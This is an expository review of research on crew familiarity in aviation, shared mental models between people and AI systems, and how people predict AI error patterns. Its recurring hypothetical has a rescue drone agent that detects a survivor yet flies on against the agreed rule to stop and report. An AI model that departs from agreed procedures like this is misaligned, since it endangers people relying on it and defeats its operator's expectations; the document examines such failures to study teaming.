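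Barker, Clothier and colleagues (1996), in *Crew resource management*, found the opposite of what NASA had found. They studied crews of the KC-135, a US Air Force tanker aircraft. Nine were fixed crews, which the Air Force kept together indefinitely, and eight were temporary crews, which flew together briefly and then disbanded, as most airline crews do. All flew the same simulated mission, which included an emergency. The fixed crews made an average of 4.4 minor errors and the temporary crews 2.6. The two groups did not differ in major errors or in trained observers' ratings of how well they worked together.

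Barker and colleagues suggest that crews may get worse when their members become too familiar with each other. The study had 17 crews, so a few unusual ones could have produced much of the gap. But the result is compatible with NASA's, because many of NASA's familiar crews had just spent three days together, while a fixed crew could have been together for much longer. Familiarity may help at first and later do harm, as long-time partners skip calls and checks that each assumes the other doesn't need. Two small studies in different aircraft can't establish that.

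On ordinary flights, familiarity seems to affect how often pilots make errors more than how well they handle them. Thomas and Petrilli found that unfamiliar crews made errors at a higher rate, and of different kinds, but handled them no worse than familiar crews did. Good handling was associated with "non-technical performance", which covers skills such as communication and decision-making, and unfamiliar crews were no worse at those. Thomas and Petrilli conclude that their results do not support the idea that unfamiliar crews are less safe. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 154 flights, since serious accidents are far too rare to show up in so small a sample, and more errors mean more chances for one to go unnoticed.

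If skills of this kind matter more than shared history, training people in them should achieve more than keeping crews together. Leedom and Simon (1995), in *Improving Team Coordination*, reported evidence for this from three studies of military aviators. Two tested standardised training in specific behaviours that help a crew coordinate. The third tested "battle rostering", the practice of assigning the same people to fly together. Training led to better coordination and performance than battle rostering did. Because separate studies tested the two methods, some of the difference may come from the aviators or the tasks. Even so, the result is evidence against the view that time together matters most. Leedom and Simon also found that changes in aviators' behaviour were a more reliable sign that training had worked than changes in their attitudes.

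### How strangers fly together

Airlines rely on standard procedures, briefings and crew resource management to help crews of strangers work together. Standard procedures assign one pilot to fly and the other to monitor, and prescribe what each should say at certain points. During an approach, for example, the monitoring pilot may have to announce when the aircraft is 1,000 feet above the airfield. The flying pilot can expect this call, and notice if it's missing, without knowing the monitoring pilot. In a briefing before takeoff or landing, the flying pilot explains how he intends to fly, what might go wrong and what he would do then, most of which a regular partner might have guessed.

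Crew resource management (CRM) trains crews to use all the people and information available to them, including cabin staff and dispatchers on the ground. Pilots learn to share out work, to question decisions and to accept being questioned. The psychologist Robert Helmreich, a pioneer of CRM, described how it moved from the classroom into everyday flying (quoted in Flight Safety Foundation, 2012). An FAA programme required participating airlines to combine CRM with technical training and to have crews practise complete flights in a simulator. Some airlines then added specific CRM behaviours to their checklists and began to assess whole crews on a simulated flight. This fits Leedom and Simon's finding, because a checklist specifies what pilots should do rather than what attitudes they should have.

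The table sets each of these methods against the part of familiarity that it replaces.

| What familiarity supplies | What airlines use instead | What this takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of who knows what | Licences, ranks and fixed roles | A licence is a good guide to what its holder can do |
| Expectations of a particular person | Standard procedures and briefings | Pilots do what they have said, and what the procedure says |
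| Settled conventions | Checklists and set phrases | Both pilots learned the same version |
| Readiness to speak up | CRM training and a duty to challenge errors | The captain will listen |

Human teams can replace much of what familiarity supplies with other methods. This matters to hospitals too, because their teams also change from day to day. In *Crew Resource Management and its Applications in Medicine*, Pizzi, Goldfarb and Nash argue for borrowing the aviation method. They write that technical training makes people good at specific tasks but doesn't address the errors that arise when people communicate and make decisions in changing conditions.

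The last column of the table shows where the method can fail. The NTSB identified 302 errors in the 37 accidents it studied, and the largest category, with 73 errors, was failure to follow procedure. In two accidents the crew tried to take off without extending the flaps, a mistake that checklists are meant to prevent. The NTSB's letter cites NASA research that attributed the problem mainly to the design concepts behind checklists and the social issues around their use, which had led some pilots to misuse checklists or ignore them.

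Procedures work between strangers because the strangers are alike in ways that the procedures do not cover. In *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues describe how the cultures of the pilots' profession, organisation and country affect what happens in a cockpit. Two pilots who have never met may have trained for years to similar standards, worked for the same airline and read the same accident reports. When the captain says that the weather looks marginal, the first officer understands that he is considering landing elsewhere, and she can hear in his voice how worried he is. They also have the same reason to want a safe landing, because both are aboard.

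Armies build this common background on purpose. Grubb, Crossland and Katz, in *Evaluating and Delivering the U.S. Army Aircrew Coordination Training Enhancement (ACTE) Program*, describe an effort to give Army aircrews around the world the same coordination training over the web. A helicopter pilot can then join a new crew in another country and already know how its members will hand over the controls. The preflight briefing can be short because it only has to cover what is particular to that flight. It would need to be far longer if one crew member had never learned why the calls matter, or came from a service that used different ones.

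## Whether an AI system can share a mental model

A language model can read an Army crew manual and answer questions about it. Whether it shares a mental model with the pilots depends on what sharing means. On one view, two parties share a model if they answer the same questions in the same way. On a stricter view, their answers must also come from comparable knowledge. Other researchers look for a team's thinking in how its members interact, so what each member knows matters less.

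An imaginary case helps to separate these views. After a flood, a person and an AI agent search for survivors with a drone flown by the agent. Before the search, both fill in the same questionnaire and give identical answers, including that the drone should stop and report if it finds someone in the water. During the search, with the battery running low, the agent detects someone in the water but flies on to finish its search pattern.

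### The same answers to the same questions

In *Shared Mental Models*, a workshop paper published in De Vos and Pitt's *Coordination, Organization, Institutions and Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2010), the computer scientists Catholijn Jonker, Birna van Riemsdijk and Bas Vermeulen defined sharing by the answers team members give to questions about their task. They wanted a definition that would fit both people and software, and software can answer such questions more easily than it can rate how closely concepts are related.

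Their method starts with a set of questions that matter for the team's goal. They illustrate it with a simulation in which agents fetch coloured blocks from 12 rooms and put them into three bins in a given order. An agent can see only the room it is in. Of the 45 questions, 36 are about how many blocks of each of three colours are in each room, and nine are about which colour belongs in each position in the bins. Agents A and B both know the order for the bins, so both can answer those nine. A has also just looked into room 1, so it can answer three more, 12 in total, while B has seen no room yet. A then tells B what it saw.

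| Measure | What it counts | Before A tells B | After A tells B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject overlap | Questions that both can answer | 9/45 = 0.20 | 12/45 = 0.27 |
| Agreement | Questions that both answer in the same way | 9/45 = 0.20 | 12/45 = 0.27 |
| Compatibility | All questions except those with contradictory answers | 45/45 = 1 | 45/45 = 1 |

Compatibility is a weak test, because two agents with no knowledge in common get a perfect score. Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen therefore base their definition on agreement. Two agents share a model to the extent θ if both can answer every question in the set and each agrees with the model on at least a fraction θ of them. If θ is 0.9, the agents may disagree with each other on up to 20 percent of the questions, because each can differ from the model on a different 10 percent. By this definition, A and B fully share a model of the bins,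 but they share no model that covers all 45 questions.

The result depends heavily on the choice of questions. Most of the 45 are about what is currently in the rooms, so they test situation awareness more than lasting knowledge. They also would not reveal a disagreement about teamwork. In another part of the example, A holds that agents should announce whatever they intend to do, while B holds that they should pass on only what others need to know. A could take B's silence to mean B has no plan, and both might set off for the same block.

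Which questions matter can also change with the task. Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2011), in *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance*, ran a pilot experiment with teams of three software agents in a similar simulation. Teams finished fastest when the agents exchanged both what they saw and what they intended. Exchanging only one of the two helped when the required sequence repeated some colours, but not when all six colours were different. Jonker and colleagues propose weighting each part of a model by its importance in the circumstances. Harbers, Jonker and van Riemsdijk also propose criteria for which knowledge a team should share, how much, and among whom. The pilot included no people, so its results don't establish which weights would suit a team of people and AI systems.

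By the definition based on answers, the drone agent and its partner share a model completely, at least for the questions on the form. Even if the form had included an item about low batteries, the agent might have answered it correctly and still flown on.

The definition works best for programs like those in the 2011 pilot, which act on the same stored beliefs that a researcher would read to get their answers. Other AI systems may answer questions by one process and act by another. If a language model fills in the questionnaire and a faster control policy flies the drone, matching answers are weak evidence of how the drone will fly. An obvious fix is to treat what an agent does in a situation as its answer to the question of what it would do there.

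### Comparable knowledge, or understanding

On the stricter view, the drone agent never shared its partner's model and only gave matching answers. Psychologists already treat people's answers as indirect evidence. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* cites Donald Norman's distinction between a user's mental model and a researcher's model of that mental model. If a pilot's questionnaire answers follow official procedure but his flying doesn't, a psychologist would conclude that the questionnaire had failed to capture what he believed.

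It is less clear how the knowledge behind an AI system's answers would need to be organised for it to share a mental model. A reasonable requirement is that its beliefs connect in the same way as a human teammate's, so that a change in one belief has the same consequences for both. If the agent learns that the battery is low, for example, that should affect its route but not its duty to report a survivor. The beliefs don't have to be stored in the same form, since nobody asks whether two nurses' brains store an operation in the same way. A researcher can check how beliefs connect in a program that reasons from a database of explicit facts and rules, but this is much harder in a neural network.

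Many systems also lack a team model, which is half of what they would have to share. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* treats the parts of an AI system that represent its job as roughly a task model, but points out that a system built for one task generally has nothing like a team model, because it makes no inferences about the people who use it. The robotic scrub nurse could at most share taskwork knowledge with a surgeon.

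Some people would require the agent not only to have comparable knowledge but also to understand why a person in the water matters. That may be reasonable to want from a rescuer, but there is no agreed test for it in a machine. Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen avoid the problem by assuming that software agents have minds in which a mental model can reside. Their calculations do not depend on this assumption because they use only the answers.

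The stricter view fits the common intuition about the drone, but it doesn't help the partner much. Unless someone can inspect the agent's knowledge in advance, the partner will see no sign that it differs from their own until the drone flies on.

### Team cognition as interaction

In 2013, the psychologist Nancy Cooke and colleagues proposed a different approach, called interactive team cognition. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* summarises it as the view that researchers can study a team's cognition as a whole, and that this cognition depends largely on how the members interact. On this approach, an AI system takes part in the team's thinking if it passes on information when others need it and responds suitably to what they do, whether or not it has a mental model.

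In the drone case, a researcher would examine the exchanges between the agent and its partner. The agent might have reported the low battery, and the partner might have seen a figure in the video and called the drone back. If the partner called it back within seconds, the team coped well even though its members had different priorities. The approach is practical because a researcher can record messages and corrections without having to determine what the agent knows.

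But shared mental models are supposed to help when there is no time to talk, and at those times there is less interaction to study and less chance to correct a mistake. Even if the two had worked together smoothly on every calm day before the flood, the partner would still need some idea of what governs the agent's behaviour to know whether the drone will stop next time. Cooke's approach is therefore better suited to judging how a team is working than to predicting what one member will do in a new situation.

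The definition based on answers is the most useful of the three for prediction, if it also counts actions. It requires no theory of machine minds, and the drone agent would not meet it.

### When only the person can adapt

Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen hold that sharing depends on similarity alone, and that accuracy is a separate quality. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* argues that similarity is not enough where designers have fixed an AI system's behaviour. Such a system may take turns in a set order, accept only certain commands or have a limited vocabulary. The person then has a correct set of expectations to adopt, so their expectations need to be assessed for accuracy.

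If a surgeon and a human nurse expect different things of a handover, either can adapt, and it may not matter which. The robotic scrub nurse receives no video from outside the patient's abdomen, so a surgeon who holds out a hand and expects the robot to react is wrong. Only the surgeon's expectation can change, however often they operate together.

The disagreement with Jonker's group is smaller than it looks. If the robot's actions count as its answers, a surgeon who predicts them accurately also agrees with the robot. However, the robot's behaviour becomes the standard for judging the surgeon's expectations. This standard does not measure the quality of the surgery, since a surgeon can correctly predict that the robot will offer the wrong instrument.

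### Two robots with one memory

Few experiments have tried to build shared mental models into robots, and their results are easy to misread. In *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, Gervits, Thurston and colleagues (2020) placed participants in a virtual spacecraft orbiting Mars. Each participant marked landmarks on a map as a rover on the surface reported them. Meanwhile, tubes in the spacecraft kept getting damaged. Two robots could repair a damaged tube, but only after the participant had switched it off.

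The robots followed the same rules in both versions of the task, but in one they shared a knowledge base, while in the other each had its own and received information about what the other robot was doing only from the participant. Teams with the shared knowledge base repaired 54 percent of the damaged tubes and marked landmarks with 81 percent accuracy, compared with 35 percent and 63 percent for the other teams. Robots with separate knowledge bases more often ended up in the same part of the spacecraft, leaving damage elsewhere unattended.

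Gervits and colleagues analysed only 26 participants after excluding ten, eight of them because their runs ended very early or they marked no landmarks correctly. The study compared the two versions on how long runs lasted and how many landmarks participants marked correctly, so these exclusions could have affected the size of the difference.

The two robots shared knowledge fully because they had the same knowledge base. But *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* points out that the experiment did not measure whether they shared a mental model with the participant. The researchers compared robots that had the shared knowledge base with robots that did not. They did not question the participants about their mental models or compare those models with what the robots had stored.

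The review makes a similar objection to the framework behind the experiment, which one of the researchers, Matthias Scheutz, had published with others in 2017. The framework sets out in detail what a robot could represent about a human teammate, including a workload estimate based on heart rate, but it provides no way to check that representation against what the person knows. The review also objects that both the framework and the experiment treat a shared mental model as something a single teammate can possess. In the original theory, a shared mental model is a relation between teammates, so a robot cannot establish one alone.

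Gervits and colleagues draw the same distinction and leave sharing between people and robots to future work. They suggest that the robots' better answers to questions may also have brought the participants' knowledge closer to the robots'. That is plausible, but participants with the better-informed robots did not rate their own situation awareness higher. The experiment provides good evidence for giving robots a common record of their work, but no direct evidence that people and robots can share a mental model.

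### Putting the questions to an AI system

To measure how much of a mental model a person and an AI system share, a researcher has to question both. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* described this as a serious obstacle in 2022, because an AI system could not easily complete a rating-scale survey or take part in an interview. Language models can now do both. It is harder to establish whether their answers predict their behaviour, because an AI system's reports about itself are not always reliable.

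Suppose a researcher describes 20 situations to the drone agent and its partner and asks each what the agent would do, and they give the same 20 answers. The researcher then puts the agent in those situations, first at a normal pace and then with little time. The agent acts as both predicted in 19 cases at the normal pace, but in only 12 when rushed. A study that compared only their answers would find perfect agreement and miss the drop in the partner's accuracy from 95 to 60 percent.

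*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* warns that questions can also alter the mental models they are meant to measure, by drawing people's attention to the topic. With a language-model agent, the question becomes part of the text the agent works from, so a question about survivors might make it more likely to stop for one. A researcher can avoid this by questioning a copy of the agent instead of the original, which is impossible with a person.

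Researchers have not settled how to study the human's mental model either. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a conference workshop proposal by Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), lists methods that range from interviews and thinking aloud to prediction tests, drawings and card sorting. These methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so their results are hard to compare. Mistakes in these models can cause harm. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a user who wrongly believes that a coding agent can't read the files on a certain list and therefore exposes sensitive data to an outside company. An interview might reveal that belief, but a prediction test would also show that it is wrong.

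The result of even a good test can go out of date. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, discuss AI agents that plan and act over many steps. Such an agent may change its plan partway through a task. Between tasks, a model update, new instructions or stored memories may change how it behaves, sometimes without the user's knowledge. Lou and colleagues conclude that agreement at one moment may not last, and that people and agents have to keep renewing it. They argue from theory, without an experiment, but their argument implies that a researcher who measures sharing should record the agent's version, instructions and memory, and repeat the test when any of them changes. It also limits the case for accuracy as the standard, since a person's model of the agent stops being accurate when the agent's behaviour changes.

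### Tool or teammate

Whether such a system counts as a "teammate" depends partly on the definition of a team. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) reviewed the research in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* and found no consistent definition. One definition they discuss requires evolving shared mental models and a machine that has a high degree of agency, communicates, conveys its intentions and depends on people as they depend on it. Another requires only that people and AI systems need to collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The drone agent and its partner clearly form a team by the second definition, but whether they meet the first depends on which view of sharing one accepts.

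Berretta and colleagues favour treating AI systems as team members because this directs attention to what employees need and to how people and machines can complement each other. They also argue that employees may accept a system more readily if they see it as a teammate. Lyons and colleagues add that people may be able to use their evolved habits of cooperation with a machine whose actions they can't predict exactly. In one experiment they cite, people were twice as likely to comply with a drone route planner when it showed them the reasons for a proposed route change.

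The same habits can mislead people. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* describes a study in which users came to expect human-like behaviour from an agent that appeared as a human-like figure. Someone who thinks of the drone agent as a colleague may assume it will stop for a person in the water. Human teammates also work under shared norms and answer for what they do. Lou and colleagues point out that AI agents can change course without the same constraints. Calling the agent a tool makes it clearer that the people who use it remain responsible.

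But "tool" can mislead too, because people expect a tool to do the same thing every time. A machine's social appeal also doesn't show how independently it acts. Lyons and colleagues contrast Paro, a robotic baby seal that people respond to warmly although it has no autonomy, with a warehouse cart that could plan its own work but has no apparent social relationship with the people around it. People who went by their social response would wrongly expect the seal to act more independently than the cart.

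Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues offer designers a better starting point in *Coactive Design*, another paper in the volume edited by De Vos and Pitt. They recommend working out how people and machines will depend on each other before deciding what the machine should do on its own. The drone's operator depends on the agent to report survivors, and the agent depends on the operator to decide whether to abandon the search pattern. Whether the designers call the agent a tool or a teammate, they need to test that it reports survivors when the battery is low.

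## How well people can predict an AI teammate

The drone's operator expected it to stop for a person in the water because nearly any human pilot would have. People often predict colleagues this way, by asking what they would do in the colleague's place and then adjusting for what they know about the colleague. *Position* (2024), a critique of exaggerated claims about AI, quotes the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, who called self-knowledge a "readily accessible base for induction" about unfamiliar agents.

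People also expect someone who can do a hard task to be able to do easier ones. A surgeon who has seen a new assistant control a difficult bleed will probably trust her to close the wound. Such trust is usually justified because people tend to learn the simple parts of a job before the hard parts. Together, the two habits give a first officer a fairly good idea of what to expect from a captain she met an hour ago. Both rely on the colleague's mind working much like other people's.

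### Abilities in a different order

An AI system can do things people find hard and still fail at things they find easy. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives examples from Meta's language model Llama 2, which calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed a question in basic arithmetic. It also kept track of football players who swapped positions, then got an almost identical question wrong.

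Researchers call this unevenness a "jagged frontier", a term from a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made them worse at others that looked similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that small changes in phrasing or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists studies in which larger models did worse on certain tests and in which more computation spent on reasoning led to less accurate answers, so people can't assume that either will improve performance.

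Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect AI to find the same problems difficult as people do. They measured the difficulty of 414 problems from an international school mathematics test by the share of people who got each one wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82 percent of the problems and the average person 67 percent, but ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Other participants then earned money for accurately predicting how ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, participants' estimates of the chance of success were 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. They gave human difficulty about half as much weight for ChatGPT as for a person, but on these problems they should have given it none.

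In a second experiment, participants repeatedly chose whether an AI system or a person should solve a problem, and saw the result each time. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI system solved 66 percent of each. After 60 choices, participants decided who would do ten more problems of each kind. Giving the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI system would yield 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 if the AI system did them all.

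When Dreyfuss and Raux gave the AI system a name and had it type out its answers like a chatbot, 55 percent of participants chose the best split and 34 percent gave the system everything. When they presented it as a "black box", 73 percent chose the best split and 15 percent gave it everything. The human manner apparently encouraged people to assume that a system that beat them on hard problems must also beat them on easy ones. The experiment had only 117 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expect an AI system's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

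Projection can also make people trust a system too little. In a study by Dreyfuss and Raux, about 900 current or expectant parents saw mistakes made by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the wrong answers were equally useless, but some were less like anything a person would say. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more human mistake than advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw the less human mistakes, 39 percent chose to receive a link to the chatbot rather than to articles, compared with 49 percent of the others. A less human mistake would be a bad sign in a human adviser, but most of the chatbot's answers were very useful.

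### What people infer from one answer

Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise from one of an AI system's answers to another. In their survey, participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task, from law to logic puzzles.

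For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model answer one didn't change people's estimate of whether it could answer the other. For example, seeing it answer a question about a television comedy had little effect on whether they thought it could add. When people did generalise, they did so consistently enough for a small language model to learn the pattern. That model predicted that a wrong answer would change people's minds more often than a right one.

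Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to show how such inferences can make a more capable model worse to use. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Each user can ask ten questions of each of these three types. A's user learns that it can do only arithmetic, asks those ten questions and gets ten right answers. B's user sees it solve a multivariable calculus problem, assumes it can do all mathematics, asks all 30 questions and gets 20 right answers and ten wrong ones. B's user is worse off than A's if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

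The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models. They used their statistical model of people's beliefs to estimate what users would expect, then scored how well those expectations matched each model's actual answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. A user with a 50 percent threshold relies on the model whenever it seems more likely to be right than wrong, while a user with a 99 percent threshold needs to be nearly certain because a mistake would have very serious consequences.

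| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Alpaca (a small model) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50 percent threshold and the worst at 99 percent, where Alpaca came first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. But the reversal is small. At the 99 percent threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt a model, on average, on the questions it gets wrong. They would have given GPT-4 about a 62 percent chance of being right on those questions, and Alpaca about 61 percent. People would have been too confident in both models, which is more important than the difference between them.

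All eight models are now obsolete, but people may still reason about newer models in the same way. In a small additional test with chemistry and logic questions, people's confidence was a better guide to whether another person would answer correctly than to whether a language model would.

### Learning where an AI system fails

A person who works with an AI system for long enough may stop relying on human difficulty and learn its error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with a game set on an assembly line. An AI system called Marvin judged whether each object was defective, and the player could accept its judgement or press a button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct judgement earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing.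 If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting pays on average when

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 0.8.

Players could not judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. It took the player about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter.

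Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people for each version of the game and excluded the worst-performing quarter to remove careless players. Players earned more when one rule described Marvin's errors (such as "red squares") than when two did (such as "red squares and small circles"). They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible rules to consider.

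Players could also learn a rule with exceptions if the exceptions all went the same way. When Marvin was wrong about 85 percent of small circles but never about anything else, players' choices improved with practice. When it was also wrong about 15 percent of other objects, their choices hardly improved and stayed about 50 percent correct. This may partly reflect the payments. Accepting Marvin's judgement of those other objects earned only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, so a player who pressed the button every time gave up little money.

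A system with a simple error boundary can therefore be a better teammate than a more accurate one. Suppose a person and an AI system have 100 cases to decide, and the person is right 80 percent of the time on every kind of case.

| | AI one | AI two |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on its own | 90 | 85 |
| Where its errors lie | Scattered among all 100 cases | All 15 in a recognisable class of 25 cases |
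| Best division of work | The person follows it every time | The person decides the 25 and follows it on the other 75 |
| Correct as a team | 90 | 75 + (0.8 × 25) = 95 |

The person can't improve on AI one by taking over some of its cases. Its errors follow no pattern, so on any case it has a 90 percent chance of being right and she has an 80 percent chance. She can improve on AI two by taking over the 25 cases in its weak class, because she would get 20 of them right and it gets only 10.

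The advantage depends on how well she recognises the class. If she takes over *n* of the 25 difficult cases and mistakenly takes over *m* of the other 75, the team gets on average

85 + 0.4*n* − 0.2*m*

cases right. Each difficult case she takes raises the chance of a correct answer from 40 to 80 percent, and each case she takes by mistake lowers it from 100 to 80 percent. Even if she makes no such mistakes, she has to recognise at least 13 of the 25 for the team to beat AI one. She also has to be good at the cases where the system is weak. If she were right about only 60 percent of them, the team would get 75 + 15 = 90, no better than with AI one.

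The robotic scrub nurse has a boundary of this kind. Its predictions were far better for the left access tube than for the scissors, so a surgeon could follow the simple rule of asking aloud for the scissors. Users have no such rule for a language model that fails when someone rewords a question.

### Studies with newer models

Experience with chatbots may not stop people from expecting an AI to choose as a person would. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked 300 people to make economic choices, such as how much to bet or give away. The same people then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and earned a bonus for getting within 10 percent of its average choice. In every problem, their average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Individuals also projected their own preferences onto GPT-4o, so those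 who gave away more expected it to give away more. People who had used systems like GPT-4o more often did not predict any better.

He and colleagues later asked another 300 people to predict other participants' choices instead. These people projected their own preferences to a similar extent, but their predictions were much more accurate. Both groups may have used the same method, which worked better for predicting people because people resemble one another. Newer models may choose more like the average person, which would make predictions about them more accurate. But if two people with different preferences each expect a model to choose as they would, at least one of them will be wrong, however good the model is.

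People don't always react badly to uneven AI performance, though. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bids were 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more.

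Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters both whether a system's pattern of errors matches what people expect and how clearly people can see the pattern. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people rely on it because they know what it can do. In the experiment, both patterns were about equally easy to see. This suggestion fits the results of the assembly-line game, where players learned arbitrary rules as long as the rules were simple.

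The bids measured willingness to use the tool, not whether people could predict its next failure. They also varied only weakly with the number of failures. A risk-neutral person would bid 45 cents if they expected a 90 percent chance of success and 25 cents if they expected 50 percent. The average bids were 27 cents after one failure in ten and 21 cents after five. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some who had seen it do well may have doubted their own ability to instruct it.

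Few studies separate the pattern of an AI's errors from their number. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, also notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

Another approach is to find out where people and AI systems differ before asking anyone to predict the AI. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* uses a method that test designers developed to detect questions that are unfair to a particular group. The method picks out questions that one group answers better or worse than its overall ability would suggest. The study compared students with six chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on a chemistry test and a university entrance exam. Subject experts then examined the questions on which students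 and chatbots diverged to work out what made them unusually easy or hard for the chatbots. If the experts can describe such questions simply, users could learn that description as a rule.

### When an AI system repeats what a person already knows

To use an AI system's advice well, a person also has to judge how much of it is new to them. Suppose a radiologist sees five equally strong clues in an X-ray, three against a fracture and two in favour. An AI system detects only the two in favour and reports a fracture. Its report adds no new evidence, but if she counts it as two more clues, she now has four in favour and three against, and she changes her mind. Economists call this kind of double-counting correlation neglect.

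Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analyse the problem mathematically. They represent each side's evidence as a number that is positive if it favours one answer and negative if it favours the other. A person who ignores the overlap bases her decision on

her own evidence + β × the AI system's evidence,

where β is her trust in the system. A β of 1 gives its evidence full weight. The overlap, λ, is the share of the system's evidence that she already has.

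Kong and colleagues show that advice can make such a person less accurate than she would be alone, but only if λ is greater than 1 − β/2 and the system is weak compared with her. If she trusts the system fully (β = 1), advice can make her less accurate only when she already has more than half of the system's evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly concludes that advice always helps when the overlap in evidence is low, even if people ignore the overlap.

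The possible harm is modest. According to Kong and colleagues' equations, advice can lower the accuracy of a person who is right 80 percent of the time and trusts the system fully to about 78.6 percent at worst. This happens when the system has a third as much evidence as she does and she already has all of it. The harm increases with the system's capability up to that point and decreases beyond it.

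MIT's press release on the research, WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, makes a stronger claim than the paper. It states that when correlation neglect is strong and the overlap is large, the team will do worse than either the person or the AI system alone. In the paper's equations, a team that does worse than the person still does better than the AI system.

Kong and colleagues also analysed data from an earlier experiment, ChatBench, in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered each question alone, then saw a response from either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and could change their answer. With this help, their accuracy rose from 61 to 82 percent.

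The estimated overlap was only 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for Llama. Participants' main mistake was to give the models' evidence too little weight, little more than a quarter of what it deserved (β = 0.285). At that weight, advice could do harm only if the overlap were above 86 percent. The data also showed that people did not ignore overlap completely. So although the theory predicts harm from double-counting, none was observed in this experiment.

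When GPT-4o's answer differed from their own, participants adopted it 70 percent of the time. Kong and colleagues calculated that a rule based on each participant's confidence and GPT-4o's record on the question would have adopted GPT-4o's answer 92 percent of the time, raising accuracy from 85.1 to 87.7 percent. A similar rule for Llama would have been 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the participants. Kong and colleagues attribute this to participants' ability to read Llama's answers and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do. People can therefore sometimes catch an error without having predicted it, if they have time to read the answer and know enough about the subject.

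Designers also face a trade-off, because a system that reasons like its user may be easier to predict but is more likely to be wrong about the same cases, where the user is least able to help. AI two was a good partner because its weaknesses were easy to recognise and the person did not share them.

### Whether better AI solves the problem

If AI systems become accurate enough, it may no longer matter whether people can predict their errors. Suppose a new version of AI two makes three errors in 100 cases instead of 15, all in the same class of 25. It gets 22 of those 25 right, while the person gets 20. If she keeps handling that class herself, the team gets 95 of the 100 cases right, but if she always accepts the system's answer, the team gets 97. Once a system is better than a person even where it is weakest, the person doesn't need to know its error boundary to choose between its answer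 and their own. On the ChatBench questions, GPT-4o alone was right 88.4 percent of the time, so participants would have done better overall by always accepting its answer.

That argument works best when all errors are equally serious and the person only has to choose whose answer to use. But an error by the drone can be fatal even if such errors are rare, and the operator also has to decide when to watch the video closely and where to send a boat. Both decisions depend on what the drone might miss.

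Rare errors are also harder to learn from. The table shows how much experience a person needs at different error rates, assuming errors occur independently.

| Error rate | Average number of cases before a person has seen five errors | Chance of seeing no errors in 30 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 33 | Less than 1% |
| 1% | 500 | 74% |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 97% |

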